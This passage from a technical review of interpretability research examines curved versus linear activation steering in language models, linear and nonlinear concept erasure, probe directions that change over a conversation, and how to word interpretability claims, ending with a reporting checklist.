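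The researchers steered last-layer activations from the average for a mean of 300 towards the average for a mean of 700. Halfway along, the output should have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. On the straight path, the standard deviation was far too large when the mean reached 500. On a spline through the average activations for intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100. An independent reproduction on the same model found the same difference.

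This is a more useful result than the one for weekdays, because the unwanted change is easy to define without reference to a fitted curve. The task itself doesn't require a curve, though. Up to a constant, the log-probability of x under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is −(x − μ)²/(2σ²). If you average this for means of 300 and 700, you get

−(x − 500)²/(2σ²) + a constant

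which is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same σ. If the logits depended linearly on the activation and the model's distributions were exactly normal, the straight line would have worked perfectly. Its failure reflects the ways in which Llama departs from this ideal. Two candidates are the rescaling of activations just before the unembedding and tails that aren't quite normal.

A wide distribution isn't always unnatural, since Llama also produces them without steering when the input justifies uncertainty. In another experiment, the mean of the incoming numbers switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of Llama's distribution adjusted quickly, but its standard deviation rose and took about 300 tokens to settle.

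The researchers also trained a probe to recognise each mean and steered with the probe vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors for 700 and 300 again widened the distribution. Changing the direction gradually to follow the vectors for the means in between kept the standard deviation steady only for means between about 300 and 500.

The effects of changing the mean and standard deviation don't add in the model's activations. The researchers fitted one curve for changes in the mean and another for changes in the standard deviation, then added the two displacements to predict activations for other combinations. The predictions differed from the actual averages, and the independent reproduction found that the errors grew with distance from the starting point. If mean and standard deviation are separate features, this violates Olah's addition condition. You could avoid that conclusion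 by treating them as one feature with two coordinates.

### Power-seeking, humour and other traits

People mostly want to steer traits that have no obvious coordinate. Raval and colleagues developed Curveball steering for such cases. It uses kernel PCA, a version of PCA that can find curved structure:

1. Map each activation h to about 20 new coordinates, φ(h). A polynomial of degree 2 or 3 determines these coordinates, so they can depend on products of the original ones.
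2. Average φ(h) over examples with the trait and over examples without it, and find the direction from one average to the other.
3. Move φ(h) some distance in that direction and map the result back to an activation with an approximate inverse.
4. Add back the part of h that the mapping had lost.

A straight line in the new coordinates usually becomes a curve in activation space. The baseline was ordinary steering with the difference between average activations. For the first four concepts in the table, the numbers are the percentage points that steering added to the probability of the matching answer in a two-way choice. For the other four, they are the increase in a score out of 100 given by a language model judge.

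| Concept | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, line | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
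| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball had a larger effect than steering along a line in 10 of the 16 comparisons, a smaller effect in five, and an equal effect in one. In some of those five, steering along a line had a much larger effect, especially for rudeness and humour in Llama. In Phi, it barely affected the two-way choices but worked well on the other four traits. The researchers may have tried steering strengths that were too small for it to affect the two-way choices.

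The table also can't show that curvature caused Curveball's wins. With a polynomial of degree 1, kernel PCA becomes ordinary PCA, so the same four steps would give a linear method with the same number of coordinates, which would be a fairer baseline than a plain difference of averages. The scores measure only the strength of the effect, so they don't show whether Curveball caused fewer side effects.

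Raval and colleagues give two further arguments that curvature matters. One uses a distortion ratio. They trained networks to compress activations into short codes and decode them, used the decoder to measure the shortest path between two activations, and divided its length by the straight-line distance between the codes. They treat ratios well above 1 as evidence against the linear hypothesis. But the path length is in units of activation and the straight-line distance is in units of code, so a decoder that only tripled every code would give a ratio of 3 everywhere in a perfectly flat space.

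Their other argument comes from artificial data on spheres of different sizes in 512 dimensions. The two methods did about equally well when the radius was above 5. At about 1.25, steering along the line moved points far from the data and Curveball did not. You'd expect this from the geometry, but the experiment exaggerates the difference because the inverse mapping returned a weighted average of the training points, so Curveball could hardly leave the data however large the step.

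### Learning the metric without labels

Fitting a spline through averages requires a label for every prompt and a decision about whether the curve closes. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, removed both requirements. They trained an encoder to turn each activation into a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. Their metric is JᵀJ + εI, where J is the encoder's Jacobian, and it is a substitute for the pullback metric that takes less computation. Unlike Wurgaft and colleagues, they searched for a geodesic, adjusting a path of 50 steps until it was as short as possible under this metric. The method still needs a list of the possible answers.

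They compared it with a line and a labelled spline on the same four tasks, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns give the deviation from natural outputs, and the last two give the probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

| Task | Line | Spline | Learned metric | Target, line or spline | Target, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
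| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The line and the spline both changed only the 64 principal components here, so this comparison isolates the effect of the route better than the one by Wurgaft and colleagues. The two scored about the same, which weakens the case for the curve only slightly because neither method steered the model much. In the weekday task, the model's top token was a weekday at only 4% of the steps along the line and 5% along the spline. It isn't clear why a spline in 64 dimensions worked so much better in the original study.

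The learned metric produced more natural outputs for weekdays and months and less natural ones for letters and ages. Its path also replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, as Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge, and this alone could explain its higher target probabilities. Every path ends at the average activation for the target answer, so a straight line through the full space would end at the same point. Oozeer and colleagues list testing that straight line as a next step. Until someone does, neither the higher target probabilities nor the more natural outputs for weekdays and months can be credited to the metric.

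Oozeer and colleagues checked the encoder against the exact pullback metric for the days of the week. The paths found with the two methods had the same deviation score, and their steps differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They conclude that the encoder is a good substitute for the exact metric. But both searches started from the straight line, so the paths would also agree if neither had moved far from it.

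The learned path also skips values. Between two ages, it passed through only 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 95% for the spline. Steering the model through the values in order still requires specifying that order.

### When a straight line is good enough

The line and the curve end at the same activation, so the choice between them doesn't affect the answer you get at the end. You can also skip the path and set the coordinates in a flat subspace directly, as Engels and colleagues did when they patched one weekday into another. The path matters when you want to stop partway, for example at a mean of 500 between 300 and 700. Even then, if you have the average activation for a mean of 500, you can use that activation directly.

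A curve is most useful for reaching values that you have no examples of. You could test this by fitting the spline without ages 40 to 49, steering to where it places 45, and comparing the result with steering along a straight line between 39 and 50. Wurgaft and colleagues fit splines that pass exactly through the average for every answer, so their main results don't show how well a curve predicts an average it wasn't fitted to.

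A straight line is also a good choice for short steps, because it stays close to a smooth curve over a short distance. It may be enough for steering between neighbouring ages or changing the tone slightly.

It is also unclear how far the results for ordered concepts extend to others. Days, months, letters and ages have known labels, and the model's answer is the concept itself. Wurgaft and colleagues say that refusal, flattery and persuasion still need testing, since those traits appear across whole passages rather than in a single token. There is no agreed scale for flattery on which to place a spline's points. Curveball doesn't need such a scale, but its mixed results suggest trying the line first and using the curve only if it does better on the same examples, at the same strength and with no more side effects.

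## Wording interpretability claims once curvature is allowed

Interpretability papers often draw conclusions about a whole model from the results of a linear tool. If a concept may lie on a curve, some common conclusions of this kind are stronger than the experiments support.

### "No linear probe finds the concept, so the model lacks it"

The Othello model is the standard warning, because linear probes failed to read the discs' colours from activations that did contain them.

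*LEACE* (2023) proved that every linear probe for a concept fails exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Here, failing means that no linear probe has a lower average loss than a constant guess, whichever convex loss you use (such as cross-entropy). The proof that equal averages make every linear probe fail is short. Because the loss is convex, replacing each activation with the average for its class can't raise a linear probe's average loss. If the class averages are all equal, the probe then gets the same input every time, so it can't beat a constant guess.

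The failure of linear probes therefore shows that two classes have the same average, but they may still be easy to tell apart. Suppose clear references to a weekday lie on a circle of radius 1, and faint ones lie on a circle of radius 0.5 around the same centre. Both classes average to the centre, so no linear probe can distinguish them, but distance from the centre separates them perfectly.

If linear probes fail, it is safer to write "no linear probe predicted this label from this layer on these inputs" than to claim that the model lacks the concept in any useful sense. To support the stronger claim, you'd also want to try nonlinear probes, other layers and other labels, and check whether the model fails at tasks that need the concept.

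### "We removed the direction, so the concept is gone"

The same theorem leads to a method for erasing a concept, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). To defeat every linear probe, it makes the class averages equal:

1. Whiten the activations.
2. Remove the directions along which the class averages differ.
3. Undo the whitening.

In symbols, this is

h → h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ)

where μ is the overall average, W is the whitening matrix and P projects onto the directions from step 2. A concept with two values costs one direction, and a concept with 18 values costs at most 17. No other linear map that defeats all linear probes changes the activations less, in mean squared distance, and this holds for every inner product at once. Erasure is a rare case where you don't have to choose one.

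To see what the guarantee leaves out, erase "weekend" from the ideal weekday circle. The average of Saturday and Sunday lies on the opposite side of the centre from the average of the other five days. LEACE deletes the axis through these two averages, which leaves one coordinate for each day:

| Fri | Thu | Sat | Wed | Sun | Tue | Mon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.97 | −0.78 | −0.43 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

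Both groups now average zero, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. But squaring the coordinate still separates them, because the weekend days give 0.19 and the others give 0, 0.61 or 0.95. All seven coordinates are also different, so you can still recover the day. Erasing the day instead of "weekend" would have flattened the whole plane to a point, because the class averages would then be the seven points themselves.

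In the original tests, LEACE reduced a linear probe for gender to chance on BERT's vectors for short biographies, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. This raised the loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on part-of-speech information that a linear probe can read. The size of the effect is less certain, since an older linear eraser raised the loss to 3.24, presumably by damaging other features too.

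Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) point out in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that nonlinear probes can still recover a concept after linear erasure. They designed a method to prevent this and tested it on tweets labelled as African-American or standard American English. The method lowered a nonlinear probe's accuracy at predicting the label from 88.0% to 57.2%, where chance is 50%. But it kept only 15 dimensions of the representation, and accuracy at predicting the tweets' sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%.

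Nonlinear erasers have improved since then. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained a network to rebuild each activation from an erased version plus the concept's value, while penalizing any dependence between the erased version and that value. On BERT's vectors for biographies, this lowered the accuracy of nonlinear probes for gender to about 56%, close to chance, and kept accuracy for profession at about 74%. They also proved that erasure is complete if both reconstruction and independence are perfect. A trained network only approximates those conditions, and the proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text, which isn't true of gender and profession. *LEACE* conjectured that no practical method can block every nonlinear reader and keep all other information intact without detailed knowledge of how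 the data arose. In the worst case, a model could store the concept in encrypted form.

Even against linear readers, the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser, and only the averages over all of it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied vectors computed from chest X-rays, which hospitals might share so that others can detect a collapsed lung. They wanted to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average vectors for patients with and without a collapsed lung, and suppose that a tube makes no difference to the average within either group. If a fraction p₁ of the patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, and a fraction p₀ of those without tubes do, the overall averages for the two tube groups differ by

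(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Since p₁ and p₀ differ, this is zero only if m₁ = m₀, in which case no linear probe can detect a collapsed lung. An eraser that equalises the overall averages and keeps the diagnosis linearly readable must therefore leave traces of the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He et al. found such traces after applying LEACE. The same algebra applies to gender among people in the same profession.

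Erasing a concept at one layer also may not remove it from the model. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased a measure of spatial extent from the residual stream of a transformer trained on astronomical data. A new linear probe's R² fell from 0.903 to about zero. After the next attention block it was 0.909, compared with 0.912 without the erasure. The model may have recovered the information from other positions or from a nonlinear encoding at the same position.

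*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) words one of its claims too strongly. Removing one direction from each of five models lowered the AUC for detecting correct answers to about 0.5, for example from 0.918 to 0.498 in Mistral 7B. The paper describes this as confirmation that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness, but the result supports only the claim that it is necessary for a linear probe. A second eraser, which removes the vectors of successive linear probes, still left an AUC of 0.72 in Mistral after 32 rounds. This fits the theorem, because blocking linear probes requires removing the difference between the class averages, and a probe's vector may point in another direction.

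*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) describes its erasure result more carefully, as reduced linear accessibility, "not absence of semantic information". It also points out that shrinking a direction erases nothing. If you divide a coordinate by ten, a new probe can compensate by making its weight on that coordinate ten times larger.

### "This direction means the concept"

When a probe is fitted to short prompts, the direction it finds may represent something else later in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They paired yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and fitted a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones. The probe worked well on new questions, but its scores reversed after a user told the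 model that it was opposite day.

Perhaps the probe had only learned which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore retrained it with opposite-day prompts included and labelled by the real facts. Then they replayed two conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe still worked on general science questions, but its scores reversed for questions about the conversation's own topic, such as whether the model experiences qualia. The accuracy of the model's answers changed in a similar way:

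| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Science fiction stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. When the script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Steering along one direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and they measured the probe after the answer, so they couldn't check whether the model uses this direction.

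These reversals aren't evidence of a curve. The activations might contain one feature for truth and another for the role the model is playing, and the probe might detect something like their product, as with colour in Othello. Or the direction might always have represented "the answer that fits the role", in which case it is stable and was mislabelled. You could test this by fitting a probe to the answers each role would give.

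A geometric account also allows a direction to change, but it has to predict how. On the ideal weekday circle, the day determines the direction of "slightly later", which is (0, 1) at Monday and (−0.43, −0.90) at Thursday, with a cosine of −0.90 between the two. Nobody has given a comparable rule for how the direction of factuality changes.

Other directions are much more stable across inputs. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats an apple" and "Bob eats a pear", and measured how the activation changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. With new names, this change had an average cosine similarity to the original direction of 0.93 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.88 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.92 in Llama 3.1 8B. The direction reversed when the facts appeared in the opposite order, so it tracks which fact came first rather than who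 is in it.

Zhou then used lists of four facts and added the matching vector to a question about a new list. Qwen answered with the intended fact in 84.1% of cases, Gemma in 53.9% and Llama in 36.2%, compared with at most 0.01% for random directions of the same length. After rescaling, a vector computed only from sentences about eating worked nearly as well for other relations as their own vectors did. The direction is therefore stable across names and several kinds of fact, but Llama's results show that a stable direction doesn't guarantee reliable steering.

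For the factuality probe, an accurate sentence would be "on short questions with no earlier conversation, this direction separates true answers from false ones".

### If any map is allowed, any algorithm fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case against responding to these limits by dropping linearity and accepting whatever map works. The paper is about causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. You choose an algorithm with some intermediate variable and an alignment map that converts a layer's activation into new coordinates. A few of these coordinates are supposed to hold the variable. You then copy them from a run on one input into a run on another, convert back, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The share of cases where it does is the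 interchange-intervention accuracy.

Researchers usually restrict the map to a rotation or reflection. Sutter and colleagues allowed any invertible map and proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that produces it.
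- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption, that every input has its own activation, is the most important. It means the map can recover the whole input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variable itself, whatever the network does with the input. The third assumption means the map can then convert the result into an activation that gives the required answer. These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for transformers before training, if you ignore rounding, though they accept that the third can fail in some models.

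Their experiments show that researchers can learn such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm checks which of the two people is named again and outputs the other. Among Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. But a nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

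In another task, a small network received two pairs of inputs and determined whether the inputs matched in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to only one. With linear maps, the accuracy for two plausible algorithms fell sharply in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, accuracy stayed near perfect in every layer, so the researchers could no longer use it to find where the network computes the comparison.

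The theorem also affects negative claims. If no two texts produce the same activation, every property of the text is some function of the activation. For a reader that can compute any function, "the model lacks the concept" is therefore always false, and "the concept is present" is uninformative about the model because it is always true.

### Restrictions that keep a curved claim testable

Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting, so the natural remedy is to test on new data. New sentences alone are not enough, because their maps worked on new sentences but failed when these used names that hadn't appeared in training. Testing a curve therefore means holding out values of the concept as well as prompts. You could fit the weekday circle to six days and predict where the seventh lies, or fit a curve for years without the 1960s and predict where that decade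 lies.

Requiring a function to be smooth also makes a claim easier to refute, but only with a limit on how sharply the function can change. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) notes that, when testing for nonlinear dependence without such a limit, you can find a very complicated function that seems to link two independent variables in any finite sample. A claim of low intrinsic dimension has the same weakness, because a single smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points in any order. A claim that the curve lies in a plane, or in six dimensions out of thousands, is much easier to refute.

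Many of the curved representations found so far already meet this standard. Researchers found the circles for weekdays and the curve for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count with linear maps into a few dimensions, and used a nonlinear step only to describe how the points are arranged there. The theorem therefore does little to undermine those results. It is a more serious problem for methods that train a separate neural network to supply the geometry, so those methods need an untrained model as a control.

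You can also report how accurate maps of increasing complexity are. In the name task, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, while a linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis for this task, but they can't formally justify the preference. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

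### A reporting checklist

To the model, location, feature and data that Lee and colleagues want stated, Yao and colleagues add the mathematical object, the procedure that produced it, the property claimed and the allowed changes of coordinates. With the controls above, a paper could report:

1. The model, layer, token position and inputs, and every label tried, including those that failed.
2. Whether the claim concerns a displacement, a probe, a subspace or a curve, and which changes of coordinates it survives.
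3. Which probes or maps were allowed, and how their complexity was limited.
4. Results for an untrained model and for shuffled labels.
5. Which values, names, topics and stages of a conversation were held out.
6. Whether the experiment showed only that the information is present, or also that the model uses it.
7. For a curve, how it compares with one direction and with a flat subspace of the same size, and whether anyone tested the points between the examples.

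The results of Engels and colleagues on weekdays show the difference in wording. In linear terms, the claim could read:

> In Mistral 7B, two linear coordinates of the layer 8 activation at the weekday's token identify the day in prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". When these coordinates are replaced with another day's and the rest of the activation is set to its mean, the new answer's logit rises above the old answer's on average.

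The geometric version adds an order, a closed shape and a role for the angle. Each of these could turn out to be false even if the linear version is true:

> In Mistral 7B, the representations of the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a closed curve in a plane. In layer 5, the angle around the centre, not the distance from it, determines which day the model treats as the input. These results don't establish that points between two days represent times between them, or that the model uses distance along the curve.
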